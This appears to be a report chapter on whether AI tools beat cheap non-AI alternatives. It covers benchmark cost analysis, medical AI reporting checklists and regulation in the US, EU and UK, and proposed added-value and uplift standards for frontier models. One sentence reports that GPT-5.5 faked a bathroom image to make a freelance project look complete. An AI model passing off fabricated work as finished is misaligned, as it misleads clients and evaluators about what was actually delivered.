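No cheap non-AI alternative comes close to the best agents on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The index consists of real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. An empty folder would score zero, and no short script could do such varied work.

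The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. Less than a year later, by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The professional's work was still better on most projects.

The professionals' fees make it possible to estimate when an agent is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects that represent over 6,000 hours of work, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 each. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a professional only if the result isn't good enough. Let W be the professional's fee, p the chance that the agent's work is acceptable, and c the cost of running the agent and checking its work. The client's average cost is

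c + (1 − p) × W,

which is less than W only if c is below p × W. For a $600 project, the agent and the checking together had to cost less than $95 at July's success rate. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project in July. A client whose projects used that whole amount would have lost money on average. If an agent succeeded on 40 percent of projects, the same spending would save $90 per project, minus the cost of checking.

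This calculation assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The July results give this assumption some support, since success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer.

Checking is a real expense because an automated judge can't yet replace a person here. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched human evaluators on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

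Even an accurate judge can greatly overstate a low success rate. If 6 projects in 100 are good enough and the judge wrongly passes 10 percent of the others, it will report about 15 successes. But the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for tracking progress.

### What cost data would add

Benchmarks increasingly report costs. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports the cost of running each agent on 300 web tasks, which ranges from $166 ($0.55 per task) for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol to about $800 ($2.67 per task) for a generic agent with Claude Opus 4.7. Dividing the total by the number of tasks completed would give the cost per success, which a buyer can compare with a person's fee. However, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular test of command-line work, doesn't track the cost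 of each run in detail.

Benchmarks should measure costs under realistic use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a novel. The benchmark asks all the questions at once, so the model reads the book only once, which costs about twice as much as looking up the relevant passages. People usually ask one question at a time, so the model has to process the book again for each question. Reading the whole book then costs over 20 times as much as looking up passages, for about the same accuracy.

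Because prices also change quickly, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts along with the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost later. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared nine models on nine benchmarks, lets users update the token prices.

The price of running an agent matters less when its mistakes are expensive. On FDE-Gym, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.24 per run and scored 0.37, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.54 and scored 0.19. The $1.30 difference is trivial to a company that is about to let an agent change its payment system. The company would learn more from knowing how often the agent made things worse and how many hours staff spent answering questions and checking the work.

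## What medical guidelines and regulators require

The main reporting guidelines for medical AI and the American and European rules for marketing it do not generally require developers to show that a tool beats a clinical score or a questionnaire. Organisations that advise health services on what to buy come closer to requiring this, because they must judge whether the tool is worth its price.

A rule can require a company to report any comparison it has made with a simpler alternative, or it can require the company to make one. Suppose a company has a model that predicts kidney failure, and hospitals already use a free score for the same purpose. Under the weaker rule, the company has to publish the score's results only if it ran the score on its test patients. If it never ran the score, it complies without reporting anything. The stronger rule would require the company to run the score,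 but its model wouldn't have to beat the score.

### Checklists for research papers

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should include so that readers can judge the study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome, whether they use regression or machine learning. STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) covers diagnostic tests. CONSORT-AI, published in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), covers randomised trials. It adds 14 items to a general checklist from 2010, which was revised in 2025.

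| Guideline | Wording on comparison |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, background | "including references to existing models" |
| TRIPOD+AI, methods | measures used, "if relevant, to compare multiple models" |
| STARD-AI, analysis | "Methods for estimating or comparing measures of diagnostic accuracy" |
| CONSORT-AI, from the 2010 list | "The interventions for each group with sufficient details to allow replication" |

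Researchers can satisfy both TRIPOD+AI items without testing an existing score, by citing it in the introduction and reporting only their own model's AUC. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". It therefore allows studies like the one of Epic's second sepsis model, in which the researchers relied on other researchers' results for SIRS and qSOFA instead of calculating those scores for their own patients.

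The checklist does make it easier for someone else to run the comparison. Researchers have to describe the model fully enough for outsiders to use it, or state what restricts access. But they can simply state that the model is proprietary, so outsiders may still be unable to test a commercial model.

Diagnostic studies need a reference standard, the method researchers trust to show who really has the disease. People can easily mistake it for a baseline. For the COVID-19 cough classifiers, the reference standard was a PCR test and the baseline was a form about symptoms. Researchers who checked the classifiers' results against PCR but never tried the form could still complete every item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, because its wording covers studies that only estimate accuracy as well as those that compare it.

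Under STARD-AI, researchers should also report which other illnesses the people without the disease had, and whether the disease is as common in the data as among the intended users. These details would have helped readers of the early cough studies, because they can reveal that a study compared sick people with healthy volunteers.

A randomised trial includes a comparison, but the researchers choose what the control group receives. A company could test its alert against wards with no alert and not find out whether a bedside score would have done as well. Liu and colleagues want reports to describe what information the control group's method produced and how staff used it, but they don't specify which method to choose. Researchers following SPIRIT, the equivalent checklist for trial protocols, should however explain their choice of comparator.

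### Do researchers follow the checklists?

*TRIPOD+AI statement* cites at least 731 studies of COVID-19 prediction models from the pandemic's first year. It also cites many reviews showing that prediction model studies, on COVID-19 and other conditions, left out key details or exaggerated their findings. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* describes the same problem in cancer research and warns that incomplete reports prevent other researchers from independently validating a model.

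*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist appeared. The median trial reported 90 percent of what the checklist asks for, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 77 to 94 percent. Much of this may reflect good general practice rather than the checklist, since only 10 of the 65 trials reported using CONSORT-AI and only 3 of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. The trial reports often omitted which version of the algorithm was tested, which matters because a hospital may be offered a different one.

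A trial that compares an AI alert with no alert can score 100 percent, so a score of 90 percent is not evidence that the trials used strong baselines. To find out how often developers test their tools against a cheap alternative, reviewers would have to count the studies that ran an established clinical score on the same patients.

Guideline authors could encourage such comparisons by adding an item that requires researchers to report how an established score performed on the same cases or explain why they didn't test one. CONSORT-AI already has a similar rule for error analysis, which researchers must either report or justify omitting. Some reasons for not testing a score would be valid. A rare disease may have no score, and old records may lack a measurement that the score needs, such as the patient's alertness. But a team with all seven NEWS measurements in its dataset would find it hard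 to justify not calculating the score.

### The American comparison with an older device

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale, called the predicate. If the new device uses different technology, it must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

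The predicate is therefore a baseline set by law, but it doesn't have to be a strong or cheap one. In an invented test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom deteriorate, three methods give these results:

| Method | Deteriorations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alert already on sale (predicate) | 60 | 150 |
| New AI alert | 62 | 145 |
| Bedside score | 68 | 140 |

The new alert does slightly better than the predicate, so these figures would support clearing it. The bedside score catches more deteriorations with fewer false alarms, but it is not part of the comparison unless the manufacturer chooses a version of it as the predicate or FDA asks for more evidence.

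Clearance through 510(k) is weak evidence that a tool adds value over existing alternatives, and a hospital should not treat it as a substitute for testing the tool against the score it already uses. Some authorised tools do clearly outperform bedside scores, as the Sepsis ImmunoScore did. Requiring every new device to beat the best alternative would have drawbacks. A second product that works as well as the first can lower prices, and an automatic tool may save nurses time even if it predicts no better than they do.

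### Software that FDA leaves alone

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so this software does not undergo even this comparison. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

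FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Software that gives one specific answer instead of several options fails the third criterion. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, including the requirement for clearance before sale.

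One of FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease or stroke from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. A company could sell it to doctors without showing FDA that it predicts better than a published risk calculator. In the British study of this kind of prediction by Weng and colleagues, logistic regression achieved most of a neural network's gain over the American guideline score.

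FDA recommends that the software or its label describe, in plain language, how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. None of these items concerns an existing score. In another FDA example, software that ranks cancer drugs, the agency wants doctors to see a summary of each drug study's strength, including whether it had a comparison arm, but it does not ask companies to say whether their own validation studies compared the software with another method.

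Whether the guidance treats software as a regulated device depends on urgency, the kind of data and whether a doctor can check the reasoning, so small changes can bring a product back under review. The heart-risk software would remain a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic data with no established relevance. Software that raises a sepsis alarm, as Epic's does, is a device. A bedside score programmed to raise the same alarm would be one too, just as a neural network would. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is also a device.

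FDA's earlier guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so software that produced one did not qualify for the exemption, according to the National Law Review. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency relaxed its policy in January 2026 as part of a wider push for deregulation. The next day, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance still refers readers to the international document that has the same name as the withdrawn guidance.

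The lighter policy does not favour AI, since it also benefits a hospital or university that turns a ten-variable regression into a calculator. That helps keep the non-AI alternative cheap. But the policy leaves buyers to compare the AI system with the calculator.

### The European rules

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation that includes "a consideration of currently available alternative treatment options". Manufacturers must also show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, given the generally acknowledged state of the art. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent certification organisation called a notified body checks the evidence.

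These duties go further than the American comparison with a single predicate, because the manufacturer has to consider what else is available. But the maker of the hypothetical alert could discuss bedside scores in its clinical evaluation without testing the alert against them, and still win approval by showing that the alert detects deterioration reliably and safely. If it advertised the alert as better than those scores, it would need evidence, since the regulation forbids misleading claims about performance.

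The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Regulators could interpret "appropriate" to mean at least as accurate as an established simple method, but the Act doesn't include that requirement. A fixed accuracy threshold would not ensure this either, because a model with an AUC of 0.80 may be a clear advance for one disease and worse than a questionnaire for another.

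### What British buyers are told to ask

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. Its advice on apps and software is in the *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last revised in August 2022. The framework is "not mandated", so NHS buyers can ignore it.

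Companies that follow the framework describe how the NHS currently handles the problem, how their product would change this, and how it would affect health, costs and staff time compared with current care. They must make this comparison, but they can base it on estimates. Acceptable sources range from clinical studies to expert opinion, so a company might meet this standard without testing its product and the current method on the same patients.

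The framework is more specific about products that treat a condition. Their comparator "should be a care option that reflects the current NHS care pathway", and NICE prefers randomised trials. The standard of evidence is lower for software that predicts risk, sorts patients by urgency or diagnoses a disease. Its maker can submit a study of accuracy against a reference standard, or a concordance study, which measures how often the software agrees with the tests doctors use now.

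A concordance study, which measures how often a tool agrees with the current test, is poor evidence of incremental value. If the two give the same yes-or-no answer for 95 percent of patients, their accuracy can differ by at most five percentage points. High agreement is useful to know about when the tool is faster or cheaper than the test, but it is a reason not to buy a more expensive tool. NICE recognises part of the problem, warning that accuracy alone "does not demonstrate clinical utility" and that companies may need to link it to evidence about patient outcomes.

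### Why the choice of comparator can decide the price

When NICE itself assesses a technology, it first defines the comparison. Its current health technology manual describes a product's value as its potential impact "compared with current practice". A consultation draft of the manual specifies that the comparators are established NHS practice or whatever existing guidance recommends, and can include "no activity" if the NHS currently does nothing.

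The option of doing nothing is realistic, but it can make a tool look like a bargain when a cheaper method would do nearly as well. Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in full health. In an invented case, the NHS does not currently screen for a certain disease:

| Option | Cost per patient | Quality-adjusted life years gained per patient |
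|---|---|---|
| No activity | £0 | 0 |
| Paper questionnaire | £2 | 0.0045 |
| AI tool | £20 | 0.0050 |

Compared with no activity, the AI tool costs £20 and adds 0.0050 years, or £4,000 per year gained. Compared with the questionnaire, it costs £18 more and adds 0.0005 years, or £36,000 per year gained. A health service willing to pay up to £30,000 per year gained would buy the tool based on the first comparison but choose the questionnaire based on the second.

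NICE's draft wording allows the second calculation if existing guidance recommends the questionnaire, even if hospitals don't use it. If nobody has recommended the questionnaire, the assessors could overlook it. Current practice is therefore the right comparator for estimating what would change if the NHS bought the tool, but not always for deciding whether to buy it.

### CaRi-Heart

Missing comparative evidence helped keep the AI product CaRi-Heart out of routine NHS use. People in England with recent chest pain often have a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors can see narrowing and fatty deposits on the scan, but not inflammation, which is also linked to heart attacks. CaRi-Heart analyses the same images for signs of inflammation and estimates the patient's risk of dying from heart disease. According to NICE, it is meant to separate high-risk from low-risk patients better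 than the clinical risk factor models doctors use now.

NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* advises the NHS to use the CaRi-Heart software only in research for now. NICE wants researchers to study, among other things, how the software's results affect doctors' decisions "compared with UK standard clinical practice", how patients' outcomes might change, what the software would cost the NHS and how well it predicts risk in a British population.

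NICE also wants researchers to identify treatments that reduce inflammation in these arteries and prevent deaths. Without such treatments, even a much better prediction might make little difference, as in the MARS-ED trial, where doctors saw an accurate risk score but almost never changed their plans.

A fair test of CaRi-Heart would need a stronger baseline than a list of risk factors. The patients have already had the scan, so their doctors know about any narrowing and fatty deposits as well as age, smoking and blood pressure. Researchers should combine all of this in a regression and measure what the software adds. If they left out the doctor's reading of the scan, CaRi-Heart could get credit for information the NHS already has.

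In NICE's *Review decision* (2025), published in November 2025, the institute announced that it would plan an update of the guidance.

NICE can provisionally recommend other products for NHS use while the company collects the missing evidence, normally within three years. The company is responsible for arranging the funding and reports to NICE every year. NICE can withdraw its recommendation if the company stops cooperating or if its studies will not answer the essential questions.

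Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, says in Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme* that the NHS will start to reimburse devices and digital tools that are clinically effective and good value, and make them available consistently across the service. This will give companies a strong commercial reason to show what their tools add to current care, even where neither a journal nor a regulator requires it.

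## What an added-value standard for frontier models could require

No organization like NICE decides whether a general-purpose AI model is worth its price. Developers compare their models with existing tools mainly to assess danger, and even Europe's code of practice for the most advanced models does not require these comparisons. Since 2025, researchers have proposed stricter rules, most of which could also apply to claims that a model is useful.

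### Where developers already make the comparison

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Anthropic and OpenAI both consider it a sign of high risk if a model gives uplift to a malicious novice who wants to make biological or chemical weapons.

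Whether a model gives uplift depends on what the novice would otherwise use, and developers have not agreed on that. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that many companies' thresholds don't make clear whether the person being helped already has AI. It also found that OpenAI used "uplift" in 2024 to mean the improvement from one model version to the next, while RAND uses it to mean any improvement in people's performance from having AI. A model slightly better than its predecessor has little uplift in the first sense, even if people do far better with it than with a search engine. Anthropic's 2026 system cards are clearer because they name the comparison, such as the tools available in 2023 or a group with only the internet.

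The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a common rule. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission says developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including whether a model significantly lowers the "barriers to entry for malicious actors" who want to build weapons or attack computer systems. The code doesn't specify which existing tools to measure those barriers against.

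The code mentions human uplift studies only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets and benchmarks. Signatories must also report how a model's scores compare with human baselines "where applicable". A company could satisfy both provisions by comparing the model's exam score with an expert's, without testing what a beginner can do with a search engine.

Under another provision, a signatory can skip independent outside evaluation of a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This mainly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different risk. Small increases in ability don't count if they don't materially raise the risk. A model that has completed the code's own risk assessment can serve as the next reference, so the baseline can move, and several small increases could add up without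 any outside evaluation. Also testing each model against a fixed internet-only baseline would show the total increase.

The code deals with large-scale risks, so it does not cover a company's claim that its model is good at accounting or customer service. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers widely publicise benchmark scores as signs of quality. These scores mostly rank models against one another, which helps a buyer who has already decided to use AI but not one who is considering whether a spreadsheet would be enough. The Remote Labor Index is an exception because its baseline is the work of paid professionals.

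### Proposals for randomised trials and model reports

*Principles and Guidelines*, published in 2026, contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI, adapted from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. One is to specify and justify what the control group receives, which could be no tool, a dummy interface, a different tool or standard practice. Everything else should be the same for both groups. For example, a company could not give only the AI group extra training and then credit the model with the whole gain. Researchers should also choose their main measure of success in advance, register the study plan, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing.

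For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines replace the usual significance level of 0.05 with 0.005. A single test of a tool that has no effect will then give a false positive about once in 200 trials instead of once in 20. The stricter level requires larger trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 296 people per group instead of about 175. The guidelines allow a weaker threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

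In the biology trials from February 2026, the gain on written questions easily passes the stricter level. In the laboratory trial, AI's apparent benefit for growing cells among people who attended nearly every session would not pass, because its p-value is about 0.03 on a simple two-sided test. The stricter level suits a hospital buying a training tool but not a company about to release a model that might help attackers, because it makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. When researchers expect little or no effect, the guidelines suggest considering an equivalence test instead.

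The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that partial adoption may not work well because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Small teams may find following all 33 guidelines too demanding.

STREAM, the proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 questions about how developers report their own tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report that includes a human baseline should describe who took part, how the researchers recruited and motivated them, how long they had and whether they could use the internet. Unmotivated or rushed participants set a low baseline, which makes the model look more capable than it is. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts or, for a weaker model, the score of a stronger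 one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with ever stronger models bring back the problem of a moving baseline.

STREAM favours baselines from human experts, which show how skilled a model is but not how much it helps a beginner. It covers uplift trials only in an appendix of preliminary advice. It also assesses how clearly a developer describes a test, not the quality of the test itself.

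After their trial on hacking, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. They also want researchers to agree on standard uplift benchmarks for cyberattacks and to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. The standard benchmarks should come first, because without them one company could report its model's improvement over its previous model and another the improvement over a web search, and a regulator couldn't compare the two.

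Official guidance is less demanding. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It describes validated baselines as "beneficial" when evaluators compare AI with other approaches, and leaves uplift studies out of its scope.

### A minimum report for any claim of value

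A list much shorter than the 33 guidelines could cover what a buyer or regulator most needs to know. The table below applies such a list to an invented product, an assistant built on a frontier model that helps bookkeepers at small firms find errors in suppliers' invoices.

| Item | What the developer reports | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative and cost | The best cheap method people could realistically use, and the price of both | Four spreadsheet rules, such as flagging repeated invoice numbers. They take half a day to set up and are then free. The assistant costs £30 a month. |
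| Equal tuning | The time and data spent on each method | One week each, using the same 3,000 old invoices |
| Same cases | Test cases that played no part in building either method | 20,000 later invoices from 50 other firms, in which auditors had found 400 errors |
| Confounders | Clues that would be missing in ordinary use | The developer removed the auditors' notes and any later corrections. |
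| Gain and interval | What the AI system adds to the alternative, including extra false alarms | The rules find 260 errors. Adding the assistant finds 60 more (interval 40 to 80), with 90 more false alarms. |
| User trial | A randomised trial, if people act on the output | 240 bookkeepers each checked 100 invoices containing 20 errors. They found 14.0 with the rules and 15.2 with the assistant as well, a gain of 1.2 (interval 0.4 to 2.0). |
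| Expiry date | The version tested, and when the result lapses | 12 months, or earlier if the developer changes the model |

The assistant raises the share of errors found by 15 percentage points when tested on past invoices, but by only 6 points when bookkeepers use it, perhaps because they dismiss some of its correct warnings. A firm should base its decision on the 6-point gain, even though the company could truthfully advertise the 15-point one.

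The firm can then work out what it would pay for each extra error found:

cost per extra error = monthly price / (errors per month × gain in the share found).

A firm that receives 200 invoices a month, 2 percent of them wrong, has four errors to find. It would pay £30 / (4 × 0.06), or £125, for each extra error found. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month and the same error rate would pay £25. If a missed error costs £60 on average, the assistant is a poor purchase for the smaller firm and probably a good one for the larger, though at the lower end of the trial's interval the larger firm would pay £75 per extra error. These figures leave out the time spent on false alarms.

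The interval should match the claim. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. A claim about invoices in general concerns the wider class, so its interval should allow for the possibility that another 50 firms would make different errors.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a one-sentence template for claims that would help keep the advertising accurate. The sentence states the people and task, the effect with its interval, the comparison, the period and the limits. For this product, it could be: "In a single session, bookkeepers at small firms found 1.2 more errors out of 20 (0.4 to 2.0) with the assistant than with spreadsheet rules alone, and its effect at larger firms is unknown."

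The EU code requires signatories to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable would no longer hold. Claims of usefulness need the same kind of statement, partly because the alternatives improve. If the spreadsheet's maker adds a free error checker, a comparison with the old version will no longer help a buyer.

### Who could enforce it

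Journals and conferences can refuse to publish papers that lack a strong baseline. They have little incentive to do so, because striking results attract readers and reviewers rarely have time to build a baseline themselves. Language models can now do some of that work, so lack of time is a weaker excuse. Optional checklists are unlikely to be enough, since few medical journals endorsed or required even CONSORT-AI. Firm requirements may work better, and *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that journals that require authors to share their data publish more reproducible results. But change may be slow, since the open-science guidelines that the paper uses as a model developed over ten years.

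Benchmark maintainers decide what appears on their leaderboards. They could run a do-nothing agent and a cheap script once, list both scores beside every model's, and reject entries that don't report their cost. They may hesitate because developers prefer benchmarks that let them show impressive progress. But running a do-nothing agent can reveal a serious flaw before outsiders find it, as it could have with τ-bench's airline tasks.

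Buyers have the strongest incentive to care whether a model adds value, because they lose money on a useless product. Many already distrust published scores. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. A low score could lead them to reject a model, but a high score did not guarantee that they would use it. People who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own tests. The sample was small, but this behaviour makes sense for people who bear the consequences of choosing a model.

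A large buyer can demand the minimum report before signing a contract and make part of the payment depend on a trial. A small firm can't run a trial with 240 bookkeepers, and companies that test products often have no reason to share the results with competitors. Public bodies are better placed to help everyone else, because they buy in large quantities and can publish what they find.

Advertising regulators can act against products that no journal or safety institute will examine. In the United States, companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had not tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. Regulators can punish unsupported comparisons in this way, but a company can avoid the problem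 by advertising a true accuracy figure without a comparison. Regulators could close part of that gap by treating such a figure as misleading when a free method does equally well.

Government institutes are best placed to check claims about danger. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND trial on hacking. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

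Martino Lena argues that the office still depends partly on developers' own definitions, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy should include the choice of baseline, so that the office could ask a developer why it compared its model with last year's model instead of a search engine.

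If the AI Office lacks the staff to run a trial, it could use independent evaluators such as SecureBio, which has assessed several models for biological risk before release and published some of its findings independently of the developers. But safety institutes have little reason to check whether a model helps bookkeepers. The most promising arrangement is for large public buyers to demand evidence of usefulness and for the AI Office to demand evidence about danger, because both can withhold something developers want.

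### Objections to a general requirement

A model can be out of date by the time a trial of it ends. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR, proposes running large trials about twice a year. Developers would still run quick benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks predict what people can do. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed. The whole laboratory trial cost less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. Skilled staff are harder to find than funding, and setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

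Some of the results also remain useful after the models are replaced. The internet-only group's success rate, for example, will be informative as long as the tasks and the available videos and textbooks don't change much, though a new control group would still be safer.

Another difficulty is that people in the control group may already use AI. Suppose AI raises success by 10 percentage points, everyone in the AI group uses it, and 30 percent of the control group secretly use it too. The trial will then measure

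10 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 7 points.

If the researchers know how many people broke the rules, they can divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the 10, assuming AI helps the rule-breakers as much as everyone else. The guidelines recommend tracking use with activity logs or browser extensions, but still keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, because people who break the rules may differ from those who don't.

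When most people already use a free chatbot for a task, banning it from the control group makes a new product look better than it is. In that case, the maker of the invoice assistant should have to show that its product does better than the free chatbot. When testing for a dangerous capability, researchers should also include a group without AI.

Some tasks have no cheap non-AI alternative. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No script or questionnaire could have done this. A minimum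 report would need only one line about the alternative, stating that mathematicians had tried for 167 years without success. STREAM similarly lets developers omit a human baseline if they explain why. Requiring that line would still be useful because it would keep companies from claiming that no alternative exists when nobody has looked for one.

Strict rules could also stifle early research, since a new method often loses to an old one that specialists have improved for decades. The first neural networks for simulating fluids would have struggled to beat the best standard solvers. Researchers who must report the comparison could still publish a method that loses and explain why it might improve, which would also reduce the number of unpublished negative results. Under the 2026 guidelines, abstracts should state the stage of the work, so that readers can tell a proof of concept from a test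 of a finished product. The full minimum report should be required only when someone claims a product is worth using.

An AI tool that is only as accurate as the alternative may also be worth buying if it saves work. In that case, the developer should claim a saving and measure it. Suppose bookkeepers find the same number of errors with and without the assistant, but checking 100 invoices takes them 45 minutes with it instead of 60. At £20 an hour, the assistant saves £5 per 100 invoices. The firm with 200 invoices a month would save £10, which is less than the £30 subscription, while the firm with 1,000 would save £50.

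The time should be measured with a clock, because users' estimates can be as wrong as those in METR's 2025 trial of software developers. The AI developer would also have to show that accuracy is equal, with a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a meaningful loss. For the larger firm, the net saving is £20 a month. If a missed error costs £60, missing one more every three months would cancel that saving.
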